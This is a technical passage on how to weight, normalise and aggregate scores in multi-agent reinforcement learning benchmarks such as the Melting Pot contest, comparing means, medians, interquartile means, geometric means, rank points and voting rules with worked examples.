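Weighting by demand means labelling each scenario with the abilities it requires and giving each ability a chosen share of the score. Tešić and colleagues found that three of the contest's 16 demands, partner choice, time pressure and ostracism, were present in exactly the same scenarios. Teaching and sanctioning also shared an identical set of scenarios. Giving all 16 demands equal weight would therefore count the first set of scenarios three times and the second twice. Some demands also appeared in too few scenarios to estimate the matching ability precisely.

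Even with good labels, someone has to decide how much each ability matters. In Tešić and colleagues' estimates, which run from 0 to 1, one of the winning team's entries has 0.97 for visiting and 0.42 for reciprocity, while an entry from team 4 has 0.51 and 0.82. If only these two abilities counted, the winning team's entry would lead whenever visiting had more than about 46% of the weight.

The Concordia organisers labelled their games before the contest began, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. Most labels marked harder scenarios. Persuasion, negotiation and coordination, for example, each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. But four of the five games required persuasion and only one required following conventions. Smith and colleagues found that persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from a simple baseline, which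 may partly reflect how often the games required it.

For a general-purpose research benchmark, weighting each game equally is the most defensible starting point, provided the games are distinct. Demand labels are then more useful for checking whether the scenarios are balanced than for setting the weights.

### Checks before release

As a first check, a designer can list the weight of every scenario and total the weights by game, type of bot, resident or visitor mode, and demand. This takes a few minutes and would have shown, for instance, that scenarios with reciprocators account for more than half of the public Clean Up score. Comparing demands across scenarios would also have exposed the duplicate labels.

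The scenarios themselves also need checking. An automatic comparison of settings would have caught the duplicate Territory scenario. The other error listed in the release notes is that clean_up_20 used a "nice" version of a bot instead of the standard one. Testing each bot on its own can't catch this kind of mistake, because the bot works as designed but is in the wrong scenario. Someone has to run the finished scenario and compare what happens with its written description.

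The scoring code can also be wrong. AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* reported that the leaderboard had been using the wrong reference scores. It had set 1 at the return of agents trained on the test scenarios and 0 at the return of a random policy, when the published rule used the best and worst baselines. The two rules gave the same reference scores for most scenarios. Changing the scale in only some scenarios changes how much they count relative to the rest, so the ranking could have changed, although the organisers expected only the numbers to change. Calculating a few scores by hand, including one where the two rules differ, would catch such an error before launch.

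Some deliberately crude agents are also worth running, such as one that always defects, one that only eats and one that attacks everyone it meets. If one of them ranks near the top, the designer should find out which scenarios put it there and whether the benchmark is meant to reward that behaviour.

Finally, the designer can rank the baseline agents under several reasonable sets of weights, and again with each game left out in turn. If the order stays the same, the exact weights matter little for those agents. If the top two swap places, as the specialist and generalist do when Clean Up's share passes one third, the designer should report that alongside the ranking.

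## Putting scores from different scenarios on one scale

Games use different reward scales, so a score that gives every scenario equal weight can still depend almost entirely on one game. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, covers three games. The highest possible return is 0.5 in Level-Based Foraging, where players collect food together, and 25 in the card game Hanabi. In Overcooked, the team gets 20 points for each dish, and no formula gives the maximum. In a plain mean of raw returns, improving from zero to the maximum return in Level-Based Foraging would raise the score as much as delivering one extra dish in every 40 episodes of Overcooked.

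Raw returns can also be misleading within a single game. A low return in Overcooked may mean that the agent is bad at working with others, or just that its partner plays badly.

The usual remedy is to rescale each return between a low reference $L$ and a high reference $H$:

$$s = \frac{R - L}{H - L}$$

The score $s$ is 0 when the return $R$ equals the low reference and 1 when it equals the high reference. If a designer multiplies every reward in a game by ten, the references scale with the returns and $s$ stays the same. The score therefore has no units, but it depends on which references the designer picked.

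### Why the references act as weights

Suppose agents P and Q play two equally weighted games. The low reference score is 0 in both games, and the high reference score is 40 in game Y.

| Agent | Return in X | Return in Y | Mean score if X's high reference is 50 | Mean score if X's high reference is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Q | 40 | 30 | 0.775 | 0.575 |

P wins with the first reference and Q with the second, although neither agent's behaviour changes. P is 20 points ahead in X and 10 behind in Y, so it leads as long as X's range is less than twice Y's. The two agents tie when X's high reference is 80.

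In general, if scenario $j$ has weight $w_j$, the gap between agents A and B is

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j}{H_j - L_j}\,\big(R_{A,j} - R_{B,j}\big)$$

Each point of return in scenario $j$ therefore adds $w_j/(H_j - L_j)$ to the aggregate score, so halving the range $H_j - L_j$ doubles the effect of each point. Shifting both references by the same amount changes every score but not the ranking.

This is also a reason not to take the references from the entrants. If the best entrant in each game set the high reference, a new entrant that returned 100 in X could put Q ahead of P without beating either overall. Fixing the references before the contest avoids this.

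Four pairs of references are common:

| References for 0 and 1 | What a score of 1 means | Can a score exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and best baselines | As good as the best earlier agent | Yes, when an agent improves on the baselines |
| Random policy and exploiter | As good as an agent trained on the test scenario | Yes, especially if that training went badly |
| Theoretical minimum and maximum | The highest return the rules allow | No |
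| Zero and approximate best response | As good as the best known reply to those partners | Yes, if the approximation is too low or the measurement is noisy |

### Baselines and exploiters

For Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues ran several standard learning algorithms, a random policy and an *exploiter*, which is an agent trained directly on the test scenario for a billion steps to maximise its own reward. They intended the random policy and the exploiter as rough lower and upper bounds. In each scenario, they gave the worst-performing agent a score of 0 and the best-performing agent a score of 1.

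The bounds often held, but in 16 scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random policy. Five of these were in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where an exploiter trained with a different algorithm did well. An exploiter's low score may therefore reflect its training method more than what is possible in the scenario.

Another failure was the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, probably because the exploiter maximises individual reward. Each focal player then has a reason to leave the cleaning to somebody else, and the orchard dies. In Clean Up, only algorithms that trained agents on shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random. A selfish exploiter is therefore a poor upper bound for a score that averages over the whole focal group.

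When the best available agent is weak, the range is narrow and scores become too high. Suppose the worst baseline returns 40 and the best returns 45. A new agent that returns 60 scores 4.0, which looks like a large advance but may only mean that the baselines learned very little. The score is also unstable. If each baseline's mean has a standard error of 2, the range of 5 has a standard error of about 2.8. With the low reference held at 40, changing the range by up to one standard error in either direction gives the same agent a score between about 2.6 and 9.2.

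A very wide range causes the opposite problem. In the game Coins, the random policy gets a large negative return, while agents that defect on each other get about zero. If, hypothetically, the random policy returned −200 and the best baseline 20, an agent that always defects and gets 0 would score 0.91. Agapiou and colleagues saw misleadingly high scores of this kind, although none of their trained agents had learned to cooperate. Using a defecting agent as the low reference would make the score more informative, as long as the best baseline clearly outperforms that agent.

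In one Collaborative Cooking scenario, the random policy even beat every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent partners while the trained agents interfered with them. If a designer set 0 at the random policy's return and 1 at the exploiter's in such a scenario, higher returns would get lower scores. For example, if the random policy's return were 50 and the exploiter's were 40, a return of 45 would score 0.5 and a return of 60 would score −1.

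Tešić and colleagues fitted a model to 26 submissions to the 2023 contest and estimated an average normalised score of about 1.2. The average entry in their data therefore beat the best baseline by a fifth of the baseline range, so a score of 1 was far from the ceiling. Only eight of 23 teams beat the best baseline overall, but the two results are compatible because a team could have several submissions in the data and the contest averaged by game.

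For their ability profiles, Tešić and colleagues needed scores between 0 and 1, so they rescaled the normalised scores a second time. After such a rescaling, a score of 1 no longer marks the best baseline. If the scores run from −1 to 4, for example, an old score of 1 becomes 0.4. If a single extreme score raised the maximum to 9, the old 1 would become 0.2. Applying one such rescaling to the whole dataset preserves the ranking by mean score, but readers can't compare the new scores with those on the leaderboard.

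### The change of references during the contest

The contest organisers corrected the leaderboard's references by replacing the random policy and the exploiter with the worst and best baselines. AIcrowd told teams that scores in some scenarios might fall slightly, but that they should expect the change to scale scores by the same factor for every team.

This is correct within a single scenario. As long as the old and new ranges are both positive, new references stretch or shift every team's score in the same way, so the order stays the same. But the argument holds for the overall ranking only if every scenario's range changes by the same factor, and most of the ranges did not change.

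The switch could only reduce the influence of the affected scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues included the random policy and the exploiter among the agents they compared, so the range from the worst score to the best can't be narrower than the range between those two agents' scores.

At least two public scenarios were probably affected. One was the Clean Up scenario with free riders, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists among the 22 used in development. The other was the Territory scenario in which the focal player visits a population that does nothing. The random policy beat some trained agents there, so it was not the worst baseline.

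An invented example for the Clean Up scenario shows how much this could matter:

| Reference | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 (random policy) | 2 (worst baseline) |
| High | 4 (exploiter) | 22 (best baseline) |
| Score for a return of 12 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the overall score, at a weight of 1/36 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A rival that returns only 2 in this scenario but has a combined lead of 0.1 from all the other scenarios would be behind under the old rule and ahead under the new one. If the exploiter had done slightly worse than the random policy, the old rule would have given higher scores to lower returns, unless the scoring code prevented it.

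The organisers' expectation was still reasonable for teams with large leads, and a team that was ahead in every scenario would have stayed ahead, again if all the ranges were positive. But teams with similar totals and different strengths could have swapped places. Recomputing the old leaderboard with the new references would have shown within minutes whether any did.

The final evaluation used the corrected rule, so the error didn't enter the final scores. It may still have influenced how teams spent their time, because a scenario with a very narrow range would have looked like the best place to gain points.

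The final evaluation also needed references for 51 new scenarios, which the published Melting Pot 2.0 results did not cover. The organisers presumably ran the older baseline agents in these scenarios. If they didn't also train a new exploiter for each one, some high references would be lower than under the original method, which would make the scores higher.

### Theoretical limits

In some games, a designer can calculate the lowest and highest possible returns from the rules. Smith and colleagues did this for the Concordia Contest, so all their scores lie between 0 and 1, and these bounds don't depend on how well anyone trained a baseline. Agents averaged 0.426 overall and nearly 0.9 in one scenario.

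The theoretical maximum may be out of reach with the co-players in the scenario, so an agent that scores 0.426 may still have achieved more than half of what a good agent could. Suppose the maximum return in a game is 100, but a co-player's behaviour limits the agent to 50. An agent that gets a return of 45 scores 0.45, although it has achieved 90% of what was possible.

Scaling scores by the theoretical maximum also reduces the scenario's weight. A 10-point advantage is then worth 0.1, whereas it would be worth 0.2 if scaled by the achievable maximum. Theoretical limits can therefore give too little weight to scenarios with difficult partners, which are often the ones a designer most wants to test.

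Smith and colleagues used the rescaled scores to analyse performance, but ranked agents mainly by Elo ratings, which depend on which agents beat which others. They said they did this because the randomised settings of their games made raw scores hard to compare.

### Best responses to each partner

The best response to a set of partners gives a high reference that takes the partners into account. Wang and colleagues use it in a measure called *best-response proximity*:

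$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi) = \underset{g}{\text{Aggr}}\;\frac{J(\pi, g)}{J(\widehat{BR}(g),\, g)}$$

Here $J(\pi,g)$ is the expected return of agent $\pi$ with a group of partners $g$, and $\widehat{BR}(g)$ is a trained approximation of the best response to that group. $\text{Aggr}$ is whichever average the designer chooses. Wang and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the ratios.

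Suppose a best response earns 200 points with an expert cook and 40 with a beginner. Agent A earns 160 with the expert and 10 with the beginner, while agent B earns 130 and 36. A has the higher mean return, 85 against 83. But as a share of the best response's score, A gets 80% and 25%, for a mean of 52.5%, while B gets 65% and 90%, for a mean of 77.5%. The raw mean hides A's failure with the beginner because few points were available in that scenario.

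The ratio also makes low returns easier to interpret. In a simulated football task, the agents that Wang and colleagues trained with the method HSP scored only 0.40 goals per episode, but their best-response proximity was 0.80, so even the best responses scored only about half a goal. Normalising did not change the ranking of the seven methods in that task.

The formula has an implicit low reference of zero, which works in Overcooked because a team that delivers nothing gets nothing. It breaks down when returns can be negative. If the best response returns −5 and an agent returns −10, the ratio is 2, and the worse agent appears to be twice as good. Players in Allelopathic Harvest can lose 10 points when others zap them, so a designer there would need an explicit low reference, as in the general formula. (Subtracting the agent's return from the best response's gives regret, which some worst-case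 scores use.)

Cost is another drawback. The formula needs a separate best response for each group of partners, and the football test had 168 combinations.

The trained best responses can also be too weak. *JaxAHT* tested this by training an agent to respond to each teammate, then running every one of these agents with every teammate. Training from scratch with a single teammate often underestimated the best possible return. For most teammates, *JaxAHT* therefore uses the highest return that any of the trained agents achieved with that teammate, even if the agent had trained with a different one. For some simple foraging teammates, it uses the return of a programmed optimal partner instead of an estimate.

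Underestimating the best response's return inflates agents' scores and gives the scenario more weight. If the true best response earns 100 but training finds one that earns only 50, an agent that earns 45 scores 0.9 instead of 0.45, and every difference between agents in that scenario counts double. This problem is likely to be worst for partners whose best response is hard to find.

Taking the highest return reduces the error, but it can overshoot slightly when returns are noisy, because the highest one may be partly luck. Running the winning response again on fresh episodes corrects for this. If a tested agent still scores clearly above 1, it has found a better response than the reference, and the designer should raise the reference and recompute all the scores.

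In games with mixed motives, the designer also has to decide what the best response should maximise. For a Melting Pot score, it should maximise the return of the whole focal group, since that is what the benchmark measures. Training on shared rewards targets this directly, but Agapiou and colleagues note that sharing makes it harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions helped. It is safer to train some agents on their own rewards and others on shared rewards, then keep whichever get the higher group return. Even then, an agent may score lower in Territory because it leaves a passive neighbour's walls alone.

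### Capping scores at 1

When scores are normalised against baselines, a very high score in one game can make up for failures in others, as Trivedi and colleagues found with the top two teams of 2023. Replacing every score $s$ with $\min(s, 1)$ removes the surplus above 1.

In the example with P and Q, when X's high reference is 50, P's score in X falls from 1.2 to 1. Its mean drops from 0.85 to 0.75, and Q wins with 0.775. The effect is larger for the three invented teams from the discussion of the contest, where A was the specialist with 2.6 and 2.2 in two games and 0.1 in the others:

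| Team | Mean without a cap | Mean with a cap at 1 | Mean with a soft cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With the cap, A drops from first to last. A team in A's position could not raise its score by working further on its two strong games and would have to improve on the weak ones.

The cap also hides real progress. B's lead over C shrinks from 0.125 to 0.025, and a team that scored 2.0 in all four games would only tie with B. The average submission to the 2023 contest scored about 1.2 in Tešić and colleagues' data, so a cap would have erased much of the difference between the leading entries. It would have been most damaging in games with weak baselines, where many teams could reach 1 without playing well.

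A soft cap is a compromise that leaves scores up to 1 unchanged and replaces any higher score $s$ with $1 + \ln s$, as in the last column of the table. A score of 2.6 becomes 1.96, and doubling any score above 1 adds the same amount. B still ranks first, with A a narrow second. However, the choice of curve is arbitrary, and a different one could change the order of A and C.

The order of capping and averaging also matters. Suppose a population scores 2.0 in one Clean Up scenario and 0 in another. If the designer averages first, the game score is 1.0 and the cap has no effect. Capping each scenario's score first gives 0.5. To stop success with one kind of partner from offsetting failure with another, the designer has to cap the scores before averaging them.

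A cap is easiest to justify when the reference is a well-tested best response, because scores above 1 should then be rare and mostly due to noise or a reference that is too low. When the references are published baselines, a contest could sensibly rank teams by their capped scores and break ties by the uncapped mean. The team with 2.0 in every game would then beat B, and A would still come last.

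## Choosing an average: mean, median, trimmed mean or ranks per substrate

Once the scores are on one scale, the designer still has to combine them, and sensible rules can produce different winners. Here are three invented agents with normalised scores on four substrates, A to D:

| Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| H | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

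S is a specialist that easily beats the best baseline in two games but is only a little better than the worst baseline in the other two. G is a generalist that roughly matches the best baseline in all four games. H is slightly better than the best baseline in three games and weak in the fourth.

| Rule | S | G | H | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.925 | S |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.10 | H |
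| Interquartile mean | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.10 | H |
| Geometric mean | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.85 | G |
| Rank points | 4 | 3 | 5 | H |

Each agent wins under at least one rule. To check whether the choice of rule could matter for two agents, a designer can sort each agent's scores from lowest to highest and compare the lists position by position. If one agent is at least as good in every position, it will never rank behind the other under the first four rules. None of the three agents has such a lead over another here. For example, H has a lower worst score than G but is ahead in the other three positions.

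### The mean

In a mean, an extra 0.1 counts the same in every game, whatever the starting score. S leads G by 1.7 in A and 0.8 in B, which outweighs its deficits of 0.8 in C and 0.7 in D. S would still tie with G if it scored −0.3 in both C and D, below the worst baseline.

The contest combined its four game scores this way, so S would have won under AIcrowd's published formula.

The mean suits an agent that will face the four games equally often, but only if a score of 2.6 is worth 13 times as much as a score of 0.2. This assumption is hard to defend when the scale depends on whichever baselines happened to exist.

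Trivedi and colleagues provide some evidence of how far scores in individual scenarios differ from the mean. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, then used each entry's mean to predict its score in each scenario. For the winning team's entry, the mean squared error was 0.048, or a typical error of about 0.22. The typical error was 0.13 for an entry from team 6 and 0.35 for one from team 11, so the mean describes team 6's entry far better. These figures are rough because each test used only about five scenarios and the organisers repeated it three times.

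### The median and the interquartile mean

The median is the middle score or, with an even number of scores, the mean of the middle two. It limits the effect of a single extreme score, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without affecting its median.

The median can also be unstable when an agent's scores fall into two clusters. S has a median of 1.0, although none of its scores is close to 1.0. Adding a fifth game would lower S's median to 0.2 if S did badly in it, or raise the median to 1.8 if S did as well as in B.

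Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. With four scores, this is the same as the median. With more, it uses half of the scores instead of the middle one or two, so it usually varies less than the median when researchers repeat an experiment.

They introduced it to reinforcement learning because training is expensive. Researchers often train an algorithm only a few times on each task, and a single lucky run can then raise the mean a lot. For $N$ runs on each of $M$ tasks, they put all $NM$ scores into one list and sort it. If $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score and $NM$ is divisible by four, the interquartile mean is

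$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{NM}\sum_{i=NM/4+1}^{3NM/4} x_{(i)}$$

Suppose an algorithm has five runs on each of four tasks. If 19 of the 20 runs score 0.5 and the other scores 6.5, the mean is 0.8 and the interquartile mean is 0.5. The interquartile mean is a better estimate of what another run would score.

However, this method doesn't distinguish between runs and tasks. If the five runs on one task are the five worst of the 20, that task doesn't count towards the score.

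*CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) reports the median, interquartile mean and mean over four Melting Pot games, two of which are variants of Collaborative Cooking. It uses only the original games, not the held-out scenarios. Its method, in which agents learn to communicate, came first on all three measures, and about a quarter of its runs had normalised scores close to 1. If every game had the same number of runs, these could be all the runs from one game or a quarter of the runs from each. The pooled results don't show which, and the interquartile mean leaves out that top quarter either way.

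Dropping bad runs can also hide unreliable training. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO, a standard algorithm, 100 times to swing a pendulum upright, and about 30% of the runs failed. If the failed runs had scored 0 and the others 1, the mean would be 0.70, but the interquartile mean would be 0.90, because it drops 25 of the 30 failures.

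A confidence interval doesn't solve this, because it shows how precisely researchers know the interquartile mean. It narrows as they add runs, even if 30% of the runs keep failing. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs on each task, as a share of the possible range. In the simplified pendulum example, that distance would be 100%.

### What the contest's robustness check could detect

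The contest organisers used the interquartile mean to check whether outliers had decided the ranking. Trivedi and colleagues applied it to episodes and found the same order of teams as with the mean, but much smaller gaps between them.

Trimming episodes within each scenario is a good way to check for lucky episodes, but it can't detect a specialist that reliably does well in some games and reliably fails in others. Suppose S plays 80 episodes in each scenario of game C and always scores between 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.2. Removing the best 20 and the worst 20 episodes from each scenario leaves its score at about 0.2. If its episodes in the other games are just as consistent, its four scores stay at 2.6, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and it still wins with a mean of 1.20.

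The smaller gaps could mean that some of the leading teams owed part of their advantage to a minority of very good episodes. For example, a team that scores 1 in 60 episodes and 5 in the other 20 has a mean of 2.0 but an interquartile mean of 1.0. Its lead over a team that always scores 0.9 would shrink from 1.1 to 0.1, but the order would not change.

Another possible explanation is that Trivedi and colleagues removed episodes from one list covering all the scenarios, rather than within each scenario. They do not specify which they did. Using one list would have removed many of the leaders' best and worst scenarios, which would also bring the teams closer together. In the example, with equal numbers of consistent episodes in every game, S's lead over G would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. But this version would also remove half of S's failures, so it would not reveal specialisation either.

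Applying the interquartile mean directly to scenarios or games is worse, because it removes the failures that a generalisation benchmark is supposed to find. H wins under this rule only because its score of 0.4 in D is dropped, and it would still win if that score were −3. With the 22 public scenarios, dropping five from each end could remove all three Allelopathic Harvest scenarios. With the 51 held-out scenarios, the rule would drop 12 from each end, almost as many scenarios as an average game had.

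The rule also removes different games for different agents. It drops H's result in D, where H is weak, but always counts at least one of S's two weak games. Entrants who know the rule in advance can neglect about a quarter of the scenarios with little harm to their scores.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root that matches the number of games. For four games it is

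$$GM = (s_A\, s_B\, s_C\, s_D)^{1/4}$$

The geometric mean rewards relative improvements, so doubling a score has the same effect whether it goes from 0.2 to 0.4 or from 1.3 to 2.6. If S improves its score in C from 0.2 to 0.3, its geometric mean rises by about 0.07. The same 0.1 improvement in A, from 2.6 to 2.7, adds only 0.006. Under the arithmetic mean, both improvements would add 0.025. The geometric mean therefore gives entrants a strong reason to work on their weakest games.

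A high score in one game can still partly make up for a low score in another. S would tie with G if it scored about 0.42 in both C and D, less than half of G's scores there.

For a similar reason, Tešić and colleagues estimate ability profiles with a model that multiplies an entry's chances of meeting each demand in a scenario, assuming that being good at one thing doesn't compensate for being unable to do another. An entry with chances of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.18, while an entry with 0.5 for both gets 0.25, although the first entry has the higher average.

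The geometric mean also reduces the influence of the high references. If every low reference is zero, changing a game's high reference multiplies every agent's score in that game by the same factor, so the agents' order under the geometric mean stays the same. In the earlier example with P and Q, the winner under the arithmetic mean depended on the high reference in game X. P and Q tie under the geometric mean whichever reference the designer uses, because their returns have the same product (60 × 20 = 40 × 30).

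The rule's main drawback is that it fails for scores of zero or below. A single score of 0 makes the whole result 0, even if the agent is excellent in every other game. One negative score makes the product negative, so it has no real fourth root. Two negative scores are more dangerous because the formula appears to work. If S scored −0.2 in both C and D instead of 0.2, the minus signs would cancel and its result would still be 0.66. Melting Pot scores can be negative, so a designer has to plan for this.

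A common fix is to add a constant to every score before multiplying and subtract it afterwards. Adding 1 would avoid the problem for any score above −1, but here it changes the winner to the specialist, S, which gets 0.952 to G's 0.949. Another fix is to raise very low scores to a small positive minimum, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen. For an agent with three scores of 1.5 and one of 0, a minimum of 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.43, while a minimum of 0.0001 gives 0.14. Designers who use either fix should publish the constant before the contest and test whether other reasonable values would change the ranking.

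### Rank points for each substrate

The contest organisers' proposed remedy, ranking teams within each substrate, leaves open how to combine the ranks. A simple way is to give each agent one point for every rival it beats in a game. With three agents, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0:

| Agent | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
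| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

This rule stops S from winning, but it still puts S above G. G scores between 0.9 and 1.0 in every game, but it comes last in A and B because both rivals do better there. S also comes last in two games, with scores of 0.2. The rule counts these last places equally, however low the score.

If H were removed, S and G would tie with two wins each. Condorcet methods and Nash averaging are different attempts to handle this dependence on other entrants.

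S could also win without improving. If H's score in D fell from 0.4 to 0.1, S would move from last to second in that game and finish with 5 points, against 4 for H and 3 for G. Small differences can also change the result. If G scored 1.2 in C instead of 1.0, it would overtake H there, and all three agents would finish with 4 points. A designer should check whether differences this small exceed the measurement noise before awarding points for them.

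Rank scoring also requires choosing how many points each place earns. If only first places counted, S would win with two, while G and H would have one each. Extra points for first place generally help specialists.

A larger field can make the rule harsher on specialists. With 23 teams, as in the contest's final, first place in a game would earn 22 points and last place 0. A specialist with two first places and two last places would get 44 points, the same as a team that came 12th in every game, so any team that consistently placed above the middle would beat it. But if many teams have nearly the same score in a game, a score difference of 0.1 could drop a good generalist ten or more places.

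Unlike the other rules, ranks aren't affected by changes to a game's references, as long as higher returns still get higher scores. This makes them useful when a designer doesn't trust the baselines enough to use them to decide how much a large win should count.

### Evidence that similar averages can hide different strengths

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this with language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They divided the problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of a model with 7 billion parameters on each level. They then tested every copy on all five levels. Three of the copies had the following accuracy:

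| Training level | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 90.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 73.0% | 64.0% | 80.1% |

The five means were all between 78.6% and 80.1%, but accuracy on the hardest problems ranged from 52% to 64%. For example, the means of the copies trained on levels 4 and 5 differ by only 0.1 percentage points, although each copy is 7 points better than the other at the level on which it trained.

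The copy trained on level 4 has the higher median, 81% to 78%, but the copy trained on level 5 has a slightly higher geometric mean, 79.3% to 78.9%. None of the scores is close to zero, so using the geometric mean makes much less difference here than in the example with S, G and H.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much the models' general abilities differ, because it tested each copy partly on its own training problems. Without the copy trained on level 5, accuracy on the hardest problems ranged only from 52% to 57%. The differences were also smaller at the easier levels and in a 3-billion-parameter model, whose copies ranged from 40% to 46.5% at level 5.

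Chen and colleagues also ran a related experiment using a separate test set with equal numbers of problems from each level. They again trained one copy per level, but kept the version of each with the best overall accuracy on this test set. The means of the larger model's copies ranged from 79% to 81.5%, and their accuracy at level 5 ranged from 47.5% to 55%. The spread at level 5 was smaller than in the first experiment, but still three times the spread in the means.

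These results concern language-model training, not multi-agent games. The models faced no unfamiliar partners, and because accuracy can't exceed 100%, none could offset failures with a score like S's 2.6. The study supports the point that similar averages can hide different strengths, but it doesn't show how often this happens in benchmarks like Melting Pot.

### Which rule answers which question

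| Question | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much normalised return does the agent get on average? | Mean | A very high score can offset several failures |
| What does the agent score in a typical game? | Median | Failures in nearly half the games may have no effect |
| Do a few unusual runs or episodes decide the ranking? | Interquartile mean within each scenario, compared with the mean | It can't detect consistent failure in particular scenarios |
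| Does the agent avoid very low scores relative to its other results? | Geometric mean | It needs positive scores |
| Which agent beats its rivals most often? | Rank points for each substrate | It ignores the size of wins and losses, and depends on who enters |

Of these rules, the geometric mean best suits a contest meant to reward generalists, provided that every score is safely above zero. If scores can be negative, a mean of scores capped at 1 is more practical and gives the same order here, with G first at 0.95, H second at 0.85 and S last at 0.60. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar measure, the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 1, it is 1 minus the capped mean. If even one serious failure is unacceptable, the minimum or the lower-tail mean is a better choice.

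As with capping, the designer must decide whether to apply the rule to games or to single scenarios. A geometric mean over the four games does not penalise a failure in one scenario if a high score in another scenario of the same game offsets it. A geometric mean over single scenarios does penalise that failure, but a single scenario is more likely than a whole game to score zero or less.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms on established benchmarks also changes with the measure, and they leave open which measure is best. Organisers should therefore choose the measure before they see any entries, because anyone who chose it afterwards could make any of S, G and H the winner.

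## Ranking agents by voting rules and game theory

Like rank points, voting rules use only the order of the agents in each scenario, so they need no common scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. The theory of elections has many rules for combining these rankings, with proofs of what each rule guarantees.

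In the earlier example with the specialist S, the generalist G and the agent H, which had one weak result, the four substrates would vote as follows:

| Substrate | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | S | H | G |
| B | S | H | G |
| C | H | G | S |
| D | G | H | S |

A *Condorcet winner* is an agent that ranks above each rival in a majority of votes. There isn't one here, because H beats G by three votes to one, but S ties with both at two votes each.

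Adding a second copy of scenario A would make S the Condorcet winner, beating both rivals by three votes to two, and adding a second copy of D would do the same for H. Duplicating a scenario therefore distorts a vote just as it distorts a mean. Lanctot and colleagues see this as an advantage, because designers can give an important task more weight by counting its vote more than once. Designers can also correct for uneven numbers of scenarios, for example by giving the nine public Clean Up scenarios one vote between them.

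Like rank points, this method ignores the size of margins. H would still beat G by three to one even if it scored −3 in D. If a designer treated gaps of up to 0.1 as ties, H would lose two of its three wins over G, and all three agents would be level.

### When no agent beats all the others

Voting rules differ mainly in how they handle cycles. Suppose nine scenarios rank three new agents. Four rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and three rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4.

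*Copeland's method* gives an agent one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. X, Y and Z each get one point in the cycle, so they tie. In the example with S, G and H, H comes first with 1.5 points, ahead of S with 1 and G with 0.5.

*Ranked pairs* accepts head-to-head results one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts X over Y (a margin of 5) and Y over Z (3), then skips Z over X (1). The final order is X, Y, Z.

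*Maximal lotteries* assign probabilities to the agents. They are defined by a game in which two people each secretly pick an agent, and the one whose agent wins the head-to-head vote receives the margin from the other. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that doesn't lose on average, whatever the other person does. In this example, it picks X with probability 3/9, Y with 1/9 and Z with 5/9, each proportional to the margin between the other two agents.

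Z therefore gets the largest probability from the maximal lottery but comes last under ranked pairs. The probabilities are a poor measure of strength in a cycle like this, and it is safer to conclude that the votes don't establish an order among the three agents. Lanctot and colleagues rank a larger field by removing every agent with a positive probability and repeating the calculation with the rest, a method they call iterative maximal lotteries.

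All three rules put a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Adding near-copies of an agent can change the result under Copeland's method, but ranked pairs and maximal lotteries resist this, which is useful when teams enter several variants of the same agent. Under Copeland's method or ranked pairs, an agent could also win the resident scenarios and the visitor scenarios separately but lose when the designer combines them. Maximal lotteries prevent this, which is one reason Lanctot and colleagues favour them. No rule that always returns a definite result can both prevent this and guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner.

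The choice of voting rule often makes little difference. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to eight learning algorithms on 54 Atari video games. No two games produced the same ranking, yet Rainbow came first under every rule. Only A3C changed places relative to the others. It came second when only first places counted but third to fifth under the other rules, and a jump like this is a simple sign that an algorithm specialises in certain games.

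### How Elo can put the wrong agent first

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are a more familiar way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

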